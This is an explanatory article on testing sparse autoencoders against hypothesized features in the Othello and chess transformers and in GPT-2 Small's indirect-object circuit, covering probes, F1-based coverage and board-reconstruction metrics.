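# Testing sparse autoencoders against features named in advance: board-game models and the indirect-object circuit

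## Sparse autoencoders and the models used to test them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs to break that internal state into parts that people can name. Nobody has a list of the parts a language model really uses, so researchers can't directly check whether an SAE has found the right ones. They can instead test SAEs on networks they already know something about, or at least have strong beliefs about. Networks trained on transcripts of Othello and chess games keep track of the board. Researchers have also traced in some detail how the language model GPT-2 Small completes a certain kind of sentence. For these networks, they can write down in advance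 what an SAE should find and then count how much of it the SAE finds.

### Activations and the autoencoder

The networks are transformers, which read a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, single characters or moves in a game) and process it in a stack of layers. At each layer, a transformer has a list of numbers for every position in the sequence. The numbers are called activations, and each list is an activation vector. The residual stream is the vector that runs through the whole stack, and each layer adds its output to it. It has 512 entries in the two board-game networks.

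A single entry seldom has one clear meaning, since it may be high on quite unrelated inputs. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, draw on an explanation from Nelson Elhage and colleagues called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in the space. Only 512 directions can be exactly perpendicular in 512 dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, and they interfere only a little as long as few are present at once. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, state the strong form of this hypothesis, which is that at a given place in the model there is a set of vectors such that every activation is approximately a sum of a few of them with non-negative coefficients.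 Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that this hypothesis is true.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector **x** with *n* entries into *m* coefficients, where *m* is usually several times *n*:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the coefficients:

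$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_d = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}_d$$

The SAE learns the matrices and the offsets **b**. Each index *i* is one latent, with an activation value *f*ᵢ that varies with the input and a fixed direction **d**ᵢ, the *i*-th column of the decoder matrix. Much of the literature calls latents "features". It is safer to keep that word for hypothesized features, the properties that researchers posit in the network before they look at any SAE, because researchers are testing whether the latents match them.

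Training lowers the sum of two terms:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total latent activation, so that most latents stay at zero on any one input, and the constant λ sets its weight. The standard design also fixes the length of each **d**ᵢ at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the coefficients and lengthening the vectors to match. The loss has no term for knights or names, so if a latent comes to represent one, it is because doing so helped produce an accurate reconstruction with a low penalty.

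Karvonen and colleagues train their SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth layer of each board-game network. Each SAE has 4,096 or 8,192 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

Three designs recur in the experiments. In the standard SAE, described above, the L1 penalty pulls active coefficients below the values that would reconstruct **x** best, an effect called shrinkage. A gated SAE uses one calculation to select which latents are on and another to set how strongly they are on, so the penalty can act on the selection without lowering the values. Karvonen and colleagues report that it needs 50% more computation per pass. A top-k SAE has no L1 penalty; it keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied this design at OpenAI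 to models as large as GPT-4.

### Two measures that need no labels

Before anyone had a list of features to compare with, researchers judged SAEs on sparsity and fidelity. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on an input. For fidelity they often use loss recovered. One runs the original model, but at the chosen layer puts the reconstruction in place of the true activation, and sees how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Write *H*orig for the model's normal prediction loss, *H*\* for its loss with the reconstruction in place, and *H*₀ for its loss when the activation is simply set to zero. Then

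$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0. If the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.5 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with zeros, the score is (10.0 − 3.5)/(10.0 − 3.0), or about 0.93.

That example also shows that the measure can make a reconstruction seem better than it is. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that *H*₀ is very large, and even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but with the reconstruction in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

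Even with a better baseline, low L0 and high fidelity together would show only that sparse sums of the **d**ᵢ come close to the activations, not that the **d**ᵢ are the directions the network uses. Gao and colleagues give the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1, whose latents densely cover the space. Every activation then has a latent almost exactly on top of it, so reconstruction is perfect with a single active latent, but the SAE is only a lookup table and has not separated the activations into features.

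Label-free measures also fail in less extreme ways in practice. Karvonen and colleagues found that their SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on two such measures, L0 and loss recovered, but the larger SAEs did better when they compared the latents with the actual state of the board.

### Probes, precision and recall

The older tool for finding a named property in a network is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to predict the property from the network's activations. For chess, Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe multiplies the 512-entry activation vector by a 512 × 13 matrix and converts the result into probabilities for the 13 possible contents of a square (nothing, or one of six kinds of piece in two colours).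 A linear classifier can do little computation itself, so an accurate probe is fair evidence that the network has already computed the property, but not that a method without labels would isolate it. These experiments therefore use the probe as a rough upper limit on how much such a method could find.

One way to score a latent against a property is to treat the latent as a classifier, counting each activation as a prediction that the property is present. Precision is the share of those predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of cases with the property in which the latent is active.

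Take 1,000 chess positions, 100 of which have a knight on f3, and a latent that is active on 80 positions, 60 of them with the knight. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its recall 60/100 = 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

Plain accuracy would be a bad substitute because a latent that never activated would be right on 900 of the 1,000 positions despite having zero recall.

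F1 has quirks that affect how the results should be read. Makelov and colleagues point out that a score of 0.8, the threshold they use for most purposes, guarantees that precision and recall are both at least about 0.67. The score is pulled strongly towards the lower of the two. For example, precision of 0.5 with recall of 0.02 gives an F1 of about 0.04, although such a latent may carry real information. F1 can also be too generous when a property is common. If 900 of the 1,000 positions have some property, a latent that is active on all 1,000 gets an F1 of 0.95 without distinguishing the positions that have the property from those that don't. In its simplest form, the score also ignores how strongly a latent is active, so a latent that is weakly active everywhere but strongly active only when the knight is on f3 will score poorly.

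### Two networks that read board games

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue transcripts of Othello games. It has 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are filled at the start. The training set was 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, so the network could learn which moves are legal but not which are good.

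Othello-GPT's training data included neither the board nor the rules, but its top prediction on unseen games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorized games, Li and colleagues retrained it without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate on unseen games was 0.02%. A version trained on a much smaller set of human championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. The SAE experiments use the version trained on synthetic games.

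Li and colleagues could read the board from the model's activations only with non-linear probes. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes are enough with suitable labels for the discs.

The chess network has the same architecture, with about 25 million parameters. Karvonen trained it on 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. It reads each game one character at a time in the usual notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), with a vocabulary of 32 characters. Karvonen reports that 99.6% of its moves are legal, and 99.8% on the positions of a separate test; Karvonen and colleagues quote the higher figure. Memory of past games cannot explain this accuracy, because in a sample of 100 games that the network played, every one differed from all the training games by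 the tenth turn.

The chess network can also play, and won 46% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, roughly the level of a player rated 1300. Because it imitates people trying to win, it may represent pins, forks and threats as well as the positions of the pieces. Researchers can therefore include these among the hypothesized features, which they can't do with Othello-GPT.

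### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

A good result on tidy board games may not carry over to ordinary language. The third test network is GPT-2 Small, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The test covers one narrow skill, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The name that occurs once is the indirect object (IO), and the repeated name is the subject (S).

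In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured success by the logit difference. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's, which equals the difference between their log-probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts the mean difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name. The correct name scored higher in 99.3% of prompts.

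The correct name can score higher than the other name without being the model's top prediction, because a third word may score higher than both. On Makelov and colleagues' prompts, the correct name scored higher than the other in about 99% of cases but was the top prediction in about 91%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. Differences between the prompts presumably account for much of the gap between the two accuracies. The logit difference is useful because it is sensitive enough to register components that influence the answer without determining it.

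The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe is made of attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, reads from them in proportion to the weights, and writes the result into the residual stream. A head "attends to" a word when it gives that word a large weight. To find which heads mattered, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They took a head's output from a similar sentence with three unrelated names, put it into the original run along one chosen route, and measured how far the logit difference fell. The model computes the circuit's main path in three steps.

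1. Duplicate-token heads operate at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write into the residual stream where that earlier occurrence was.
2. S-inhibition heads operate at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up what the earlier heads wrote there, and pass on a signal that lowers the attention which later heads pay to "John".
3. Name-mover heads also operate at "to". They attend to names earlier in the sentence and copy the name they attend to into the prediction. With "John" suppressed, that is mostly "Mary".

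Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position. They separated the two by replacing these heads' output with output from altered sentences. The logit difference between the right and wrong names was normally 3.55. It fell to 1.77 with the identity signal inverted, to −0.99 with the position signal inverted, and to −3.16 with both inverted, so the model then preferred the wrong name about as firmly as it had preferred the right one. The position signal evidently has the larger effect. One might therefore expect an SAE trained on this circuit's activations to have latents for the subject's name and the order of the names, and, in the name-mover heads, for the indirect object's name.

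The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Induction heads, which take input from previous-token heads, provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Two negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, and researchers can only guess why. Surprisingly, knocking out all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over.

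Wang and colleagues tested this account by replacing the output of every attention head outside the circuit with an average, which preserved 87% of the original logit difference. They also tested a prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause more errors, and it did. When an extra sentence repeated the other name, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of prompts, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the subject instead.

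A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares their behavior. The two behaved alike when heads were removed at random or a class at a time. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the whole model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The analysis also covers only attention heads. GPT-2 Small has MLP layers between its attention layers, and it cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first are knocked out. Wang and colleagues left the role of these layers to later work.

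## What is known in advance about the game and about the network

Researchers often call the list of properties in such a test "ground truth". The phrase covers four different claims. Take the property "the disc on c4 belongs to the player to move" in Othello. Someone who calls it ground truth might mean any of the following:

- It is true of the position, by the rules of the game.
- A probe can decode it from the network's activations.
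- The network uses it to choose its output.
- It is one of the units in which the network stores information.

Only the claim about the rules is certain, because a short program can replay the moves and compute what is on c4 without using the network. The other claims are about the network, and each needs its own evidence. The last claim matters most to the comparison because researchers want an SAE to find the network's units, but it is also the hardest to establish.

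### Where the claims come apart

A property can be true of a position even if it can't be decoded from the network's activations. "White can force checkmate within fifteen moves" is true or false of every chess position, just as "there is a knight on f3" is. But a network that plays at about the level of a 1300-rated player almost certainly doesn't compute whether White has such a forced mate, so a linear probe would find little trace of it.

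Whether a property is decodable also depends on the probe. In a board game, the moves determine the whole position. If an activation vector preserved all the moves, a powerful enough probe could compute any property of the position from them, including properties the network had never computed.

A property can also be decodable when the network doesn't use it. One example is whether there is a disc on e3. Discs never leave an Othello board, so e3 is occupied exactly when someone has played there, which Li and colleagues point out is a linear function of the input. A network with random weights scrambles the information about moves but doesn't erase it. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, their linear probes classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 26.7% after the first layer, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". Nearly all the untrained network's moves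 were illegal, so it was plainly not using the board.

Finally, the network can use a property without storing it as a unit. Suppose that its units are records of short lines, such as "b4 and c4 both belong to the opponent" and "c4 and c5 both belong to the opponent", and that it has no separate record of c4. A linear probe for c4 could add up the records that involve c4 and be quite accurate. If the network chose its moves from those records, changing them together would affect its moves as changing the disc on c4 should.

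The same problem arises with IOI. Whoever writes the prompt decides which name is the indirect object, but that doesn't determine how GPT-2 Small stores this information.

### From black and white to mine and yours

Researchers have already had to revise the Othello hypothesis once. Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. The linear probes' lowest error rate at any layer was 20.4%, only a few points better than on the untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reached 1.7%, but stayed above 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not linearly.

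In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg kept the same network and linear probe but relabelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6% at the best layer.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *s* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then the color of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is

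$$c = s \times p$$

A network can store *s* and *p* along separate directions, and a linear probe can read either of them, but no weighted sum of *s* and *p* equals their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute their product, so the earlier nonlinear probes were probably computing part of the answer rather than reading all of it from the network.

The relative labels also suit the task, because a move is legal if it traps a line of "your" discs between two of "mine", whichever color is to move. A network that uses these labels needs only one version of the rule. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found attention heads that attend only to every other move, as expected if the network separates the two players' moves in this way. They call the original choice of labels an example of "projecting our preconceptions".

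To judge how much an accuracy of 75% shows, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses a baseline that has no access to the network. The baseline's inputs for each square are whether anyone has played there, which player did and how long ago, but it does not compute which discs have been flipped. Garg calls the baseline's accuracy the floor, and measures how much of the gap between the floor and a perfect score a probe closes.

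| Probe and labels | Best accuracy in Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg | Accuracy in Garg | Garg's floor | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% | 74.5% | 80% | below the floor |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% | 89.2% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% | 98.6% | 81% | 92% |

Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the earlier researchers did, so the accuracies in that column are lower bounds, but the contrast between the two linear probes is still clear. Giving a linear decoder the network's activations as well as the placement of the discs didn't improve its accuracy on black and white at all, but raised its accuracy on "mine" and "yours" by 18 percentage points. The network therefore computes the effect of the flips, and a linear probe can read the result only in the relative labels.

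The properties used to test an SAE have to follow this revision. Karvonen and colleagues describe their Othello properties as black and white discs on particular squares, while *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) applies the same metrics to properties defined relative to the player to move. If Karvonen's list really were in absolute colors, an SAE could recover the network's own encoding perfectly and still score badly.

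### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses the board, researchers edit its activations so that the probe decodes a different board. They then let the network finish its computation and check whether its moves fit the edited board or the real one.

Li and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board by gradient descent, adjusting the activations until their nonlinear probe's output matched the disc they wanted. For an edited board with *N* legal moves, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted two kinds of error: illegal moves that were included and legal moves that were missing. Over 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors was 0.12 with the edit and 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized continuations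 for those boards, so this is good evidence that it computes legal moves from its representation of the board.

But a single edit was not enough. In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored the original disc, presumably from move information that the edit had left unchanged. They got their best results by editing five layers in succession.

With the relative labels, the edit is an addition. To turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine", Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors. Baldwin (2024) repeated this kind of edit in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, with nearly perfect results.

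Karvonen likewise used the directions learned by his linear probes to edit the chess network's internal representation of the board, to check that the network relies on it. The experiment is evidence that the network uses which piece is on each square, but not necessarily that it uses pins and forks. Karvonen and colleagues chose those features from their knowledge of chess and from earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero, and the probe scores for them have to be considered separately.

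The edits show that the network uses the decodable board state, but they are much weaker evidence of how the network stores it. Li and colleagues' edits in terms of black and white worked about as well as the later edits in terms of "mine" and "yours", with 0.12 errors against 0.10. This is expected because the player to move is fixed in any one position, so turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. Successful edits therefore couldn't have shown that the original labels were wrong.

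The edits also don't show that the board is the network's only route to a legal move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg recorded the earliest layer at which their probes got the whole board right, and the earliest at which the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about move 30, the moves were often all legal at an earlier layer than the board was right, increasingly often as the game went on. This still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the full board. Yet editing the board late in the game still cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use the board alongside something else.

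They also found that a linear probe can identify which discs the latest move has flipped, with an F1 score of up to 0.97. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board on which that disc had not flipped. The network represents flips separately from what is on each square, even though they are just the difference between one board and the next. An SAE might therefore well have latents for flips that match nothing on a list of what is on each square.

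### Doubts about a single board model

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) examined how Othello-GPT works out the board and how it reads the legal moves from it. They found the process messier than a program with one part for each step. Their best guess is that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area and right most of the time.

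One of these rules applies when a player has just played a4 and neither b4 nor c4 is empty. The early layers then shift the representation of b4, c4 and d4 towards "theirs". The rule misfires if b4 or c4 is really "mine", and the network then takes longer to reach the right answer because later layers have to outweigh the mistake. Lin and colleagues saw the represented state of squares switch back and forth between layers in many games, which is consistent with the network adding up many fallible rules.

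To study legal moves, Lin and colleagues looked at single neurons in the MLP layers. Othello has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs and one of the mover's own discs at the end. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. In three of the later layers, such neurons cover 75.2% of all the patterns. Switching off a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move it detects by an average of 1.5 percentage points and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. In the last layer, switching neurons off instead raised the probability of their moves by about 15 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that these final neurons even out the probabilities because the training games consist of random legal moves.

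Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated this search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* by fitting a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the board state. Cao and colleagues report that the neurons for the trapping rule are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

One reader of the original post argued that a collection of local rules need not count against a board model. A program that checks for legal moves with a few nested loops also carries out a long series of local checks when it runs. If all the checks ran at once, as they must in a network with few layers, they could look like unrelated rules even though a short description generated all of them. Another reader pointed out that a transformer can't feed its finished board for one move into its calculation for the next, because it finishes the earlier board too late to use it in the same layer,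 so it has to work with partly computed boards. Lin and colleagues call their post an interim report and don't rule out a compact algorithm.

Their findings are compatible with what the probes and edits established, because the rules do produce a representation of the board, and that representation does affect the moves. But the findings also affect which features we should expect an SAE to learn. Some of the pattern neurons write into the residual stream before the point at which Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs read it. The stream there contains information about individual squares, lines of discs and which moves are legal, so there is no strong reason to expect an SAE's features to represent squares rather than lines or legal moves.

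Even the squares may not be separate units. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, start from the fact that a square and a color are different concepts. A standard linear probe learns 192 unrelated directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Their probe learns a vector **r** for each square and a vector **f** for each color and combines them:

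$$\text{score}(\text{square}, \text{color}) = \mathbf{r}_{\text{square}}^{\top}\, M(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{f}_{\text{color}}$$

Here *M*(**x**) is a matrix that depends linearly on the activation vector **x**. Each combination of square and color still has its own direction, but the directions are built from shared parts. Cao and colleagues fitted both kinds of probe to Othello-GPT. The combined probe was 99.2% accurate with 58% as many parameters as the standard probe, which was 99.4% accurate. Decoding accuracy therefore hardly distinguishes a description in which "c4 is mine" is a basic item from one in which it is a compound.

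Researchers have also tested how far the board model generalizes. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and argue that the results support the hypothesis more directly than the earlier probes did. Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less favorable result for the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, that network may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games when someone replaces a small share of its moves with other legal ones. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes could still read the board from this network with over 90% accuracy, so a probe can do well on a network that has no consistent board model. The network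 trained on random games, which the SAE experiments use, did not have these faults.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) makes it possible to study the question with more than one game. It defines a game by its starting board and its rules for which moves are legal and how the board is updated. Two games with different update rules can turn the same sequence of moves into different boards, so the facts about a position depend on which game is being played.

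Cao and colleagues studied the rules of the game rather than the state of the board. In computer-generated games of random legal moves, they replaced one move with an illegal one, either on an occupied square, on an empty square where it trapped nothing, or on a square where only the opponent could have played. A linear probe distinguished legal moves from illegal ones with 89% accuracy. They also tried a detector that uses no labels, based on how far the activation vector moves from one turn to the next. An illegal move tends to produce an unusually short step. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector gave the illegal one the higher score 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to about 75% when they measured the step between the latents of a gated SAE instead. That SAE was the best of eight compared on the same games, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new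 ones.

Another of their experiments shows that the represented board follows the rules closely. They took 1,000 moves that each flip exactly one disc and compared each with another legal move from the same position that does not flip that disc. The probe's reading of the disc changed sides as the rules require, with an average gap of 14 logits between the two cases. All of these results come from decoding, and Cao and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether the network uses any representation of legality when it chooses a move.

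### Networks with planted features

In some settings, researchers know the features because they put them there. In the simplest case, synthetic data, they choose a set of directions and make each vector by adding up a few of them with random coefficients. An SAE trained on these vectors should recover the directions, and researchers can check this by comparing them with its decoder one by one. Karvonen and colleagues place their board-game models between this kind of test and natural language.

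A compiled transformer can show whether an SAE finds what a network uses, which synthetic data can't do because it doesn't come from a network. A researcher writes a short program, and a compiler translates it into transformer weights, giving each variable a known place in the residual stream. If the program kept a variable for square c4, then by construction c4 would be decodable, the network would use it, and it would be a unit of storage.

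Li and colleagues chose the synthetic games used to train Othello-GPT, but training determined how the network represents them. The same limit applies in Garg's simpler setting, where small transformers learn to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. Garg knows the task's statistics exactly, including how much the true effects vary between studies, but still needs probes to estimate what the networks represent. The probe for that variation closes 84% of the gap between the floor and the best possible prediction.

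Planted features are known with certainty, but results on them may not hold for trained networks. Synthetic vectors usually satisfy the assumption behind SAEs exactly, since each one is a sum of a few directions, and an SAE that does well on them may do worse where the assumption is only roughly true. In a compiled network, the compiler often puts variables in separate dimensions that don't interfere with one another. Nothing in training requires this separation, and SAEs are meant to untangle the overlapping directions of a trained network.

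## Matching latents to board properties in chess and Othello models

The simplest way to test an SAE on a trained board-game network is to list properties of the position and count how many have a matching latent. The count depends heavily on the definition of a match. On Othello, researchers matched a twentieth of the listed properties under one definition and recovered nearly the whole board under another.

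### An early test on Othello

Robert Huben ran such a test in 2024 on an Othello network he had trained with the same architecture as Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT. His list had 192 properties, because each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold the current player's disc, or hold the opponent's disc. He first checked which of these properties a linear probe could read from the residual stream at layer 6.

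Huben scored both probes and latents by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a classifier gives a higher value to a randomly chosen position that has the property than to a randomly chosen position that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Unlike F1, AUROC doesn't need a cut-off between "on" and "off". Huben required a score of 0.9, a threshold he admitted was somewhat arbitrary, and his probes met it for 180 of the 192 properties. The other 12 concern the four central squares, which have discs on them from the start.

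Huben then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream. About 122 latents were active on a typical position. He thought this was sparse enough, since an SAE with one latent for each possible state of each square would need 64 active at a time, plus some for whatever else the network represents.

Only 9 of the 180 properties had a latent with an AUROC above 0.9, and all nine were of the form "this square is empty". Among latents for which player's disc was on a square, the best reached 0.86, for a corner, and the best away from the corners reached 0.83. Empty squares and corners are the easy cases, because a square stays empty until someone plays there and nobody can flip a disc in a corner. Almost none of the SAE's latents matched properties that depend on working out the flips. Huben retrained the SAE with ten random seeds, and the successes again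 clustered in the corners and the ring of squares around the center.

Some of the other latents were still interpretable. One activated strongly when the five squares from f2 to f6 were all white, and more weakly when e2 to e6 were all white. It seems to represent a line of discs, which was not on Huben's list.

The experiment had several weak points. Huben trained his network on 640,000 games, compared with 20 million for the original, and 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01%. His probes were wrong about 10% of the time, while other researchers had reduced the error to 0.5%. His network may therefore have represented the board less cleanly than the original did. His SAE also used the same vectors for encoding and decoding. When readers suggested separate vectors and earlier layers, he tried both, and the count rose from 9 to 33 of 180. Squares between the inner ring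 and the edge still had almost no good latents.

The network's poor quality probably doesn't explain the result. Another group said informally that they had trained SAEs of several sizes on layer 6 of Li and colleagues' network and found much the same thing, but they never wrote it up. Around the same time, Zhengfu He and colleagues used latents to trace circuits through an Othello model. They reported latents for every type of property that earlier researchers had probed for, but apparently not what share of the listed properties those latents covered. Readers also disputed whether single squares were the right things to look for.

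Another researcher used Huben's code to test whether the L1 penalty was the problem. The SAEs took the residual stream after layer 3 as input, and the score was again the number of board properties with a latent above 0.9.

| How training makes the latents sparse | Properties matched, of 180 |
|---|---|
| No sparsity pressure | 1 |
| L1 penalty | 29 |
| Top-k, all other latents set to zero | 34 |
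| Smooth approximation to the number of active latents | 38 |
| Number of latents kept varies with the input | 43 |
| Top-k, all other latents reduced to small values | 45 |

Two further penalties did no better than L1, and even the best method matched only a quarter of the list. The figures are the best from a small search guided by intuition, so the ranking of the better methods may not mean much. But an SAE trained without sparsity pressure made only one match, which suggests that learning to reconstruct the activations isn't enough for an SAE to represent squares.

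### Coverage

Huben's count excludes any latent that falls just below the threshold. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the count with an average, which they call coverage. They also used longer lists of board properties. Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, which makes 768 properties of the form "there is a white knight on f3". Othello has 128, since they leave out empty squares. A separate chess list has 140 properties that matter for strategy or for finding legal moves.

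The main text describes the Othello discs as black and white, but the appendix explains that the labels are "mine" and "yours". The researchers take activations only when White is about to move, so "white" and "mine" mean the same thing in the positions they score. Their SAEs therefore don't lose points for using the network's relative encoding.

For example, one chess latent was active with a knight on e7 when White was to move and on e2 when Black was to move. In absolute terms, it mixes two squares at opposite ends of the board, but relative to the player to move, both cases are an opponent's knight on the e-file, one rank from the opponent's back rank.

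To compute coverage:

1. Find the highest activation that each latent reaches on a large sample. Karvonen's post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* (2024) gives the sample size as 256,000 tokens.
2. Choose a fraction *t* from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Count a latent as "on" when its activation is above *t* times its maximum.
3. For one property, compute the F1 score of every latent as a classifier.
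4. Keep the score of the best latent.
5. Repeat for every property on the list and take the mean.

Write φ*ᵢ,ₜ* for latent *i* turned into an on-off classifier with fraction *t*, and *G* for the list of properties. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{t}\ \max_{i}\ F_1(\varphi_{i,t};\, g)$$

The fraction *t* deals with latents that activate weakly on many kinds of positions but strongly only on positions with the property. If a latent's maximum is 10 and *t* is 0.2, activations of 2 or less count as off. The best value is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The accompanying text describes a single *t* for the whole list, but the formula allows each property its own *t*, which can raise the score but never lower it.

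A coverage of 1 would mean that every property has a latent that is on exactly when the property holds. The formula allows one latent to match several properties, and latents that match nothing on the list don't lower the score. Karvonen also points out in his post that nobody knows what score a faithful SAE should get. If the network doesn't store the board square by square, that score could be well below 1.

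### Board reconstruction

The other measure allows for latents that represent several pieces at once. Karvonen's post motivates this partly with studies of human players. Chess experts remember realistic positions very well but not random arrangements of pieces, which suggests that they remember familiar patterns rather than the contents of each square, and a network might do the same.

For example, when latent 172 of one chess SAE is active, a white knight is on f3 98% of the time, rising to 100% when the activation is above 20% of its maximum. A black bishop is on g4 79% of the time when the latent is active, and 98% of the time when the activation is above half its maximum. Black pawns are spread over many squares. A bishop on g4 often pins a knight on f3 to the queen behind it, so the latent may represent that pattern or, as one reader suggested, a particular opening. Either way, its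 activation reliably indicates a knight on f3, but it must be inactive in most positions that have one, since knights stand on f3 in all sorts of games.

Board reconstruction uses these high-precision latents together to predict the board. Karvonen and colleagues take 1,000 games and find, for each latent, every property that it indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. In 1,000 new games, they predict that a property holds if at least one of its latents is on, and that it doesn't hold otherwise. They compute the F1 score of the predicted board against the real one for each position, then average the scores. They don't score empty squares, so leaving squares blank earns no credit, and a position where no high-precision latent is on scores zero.

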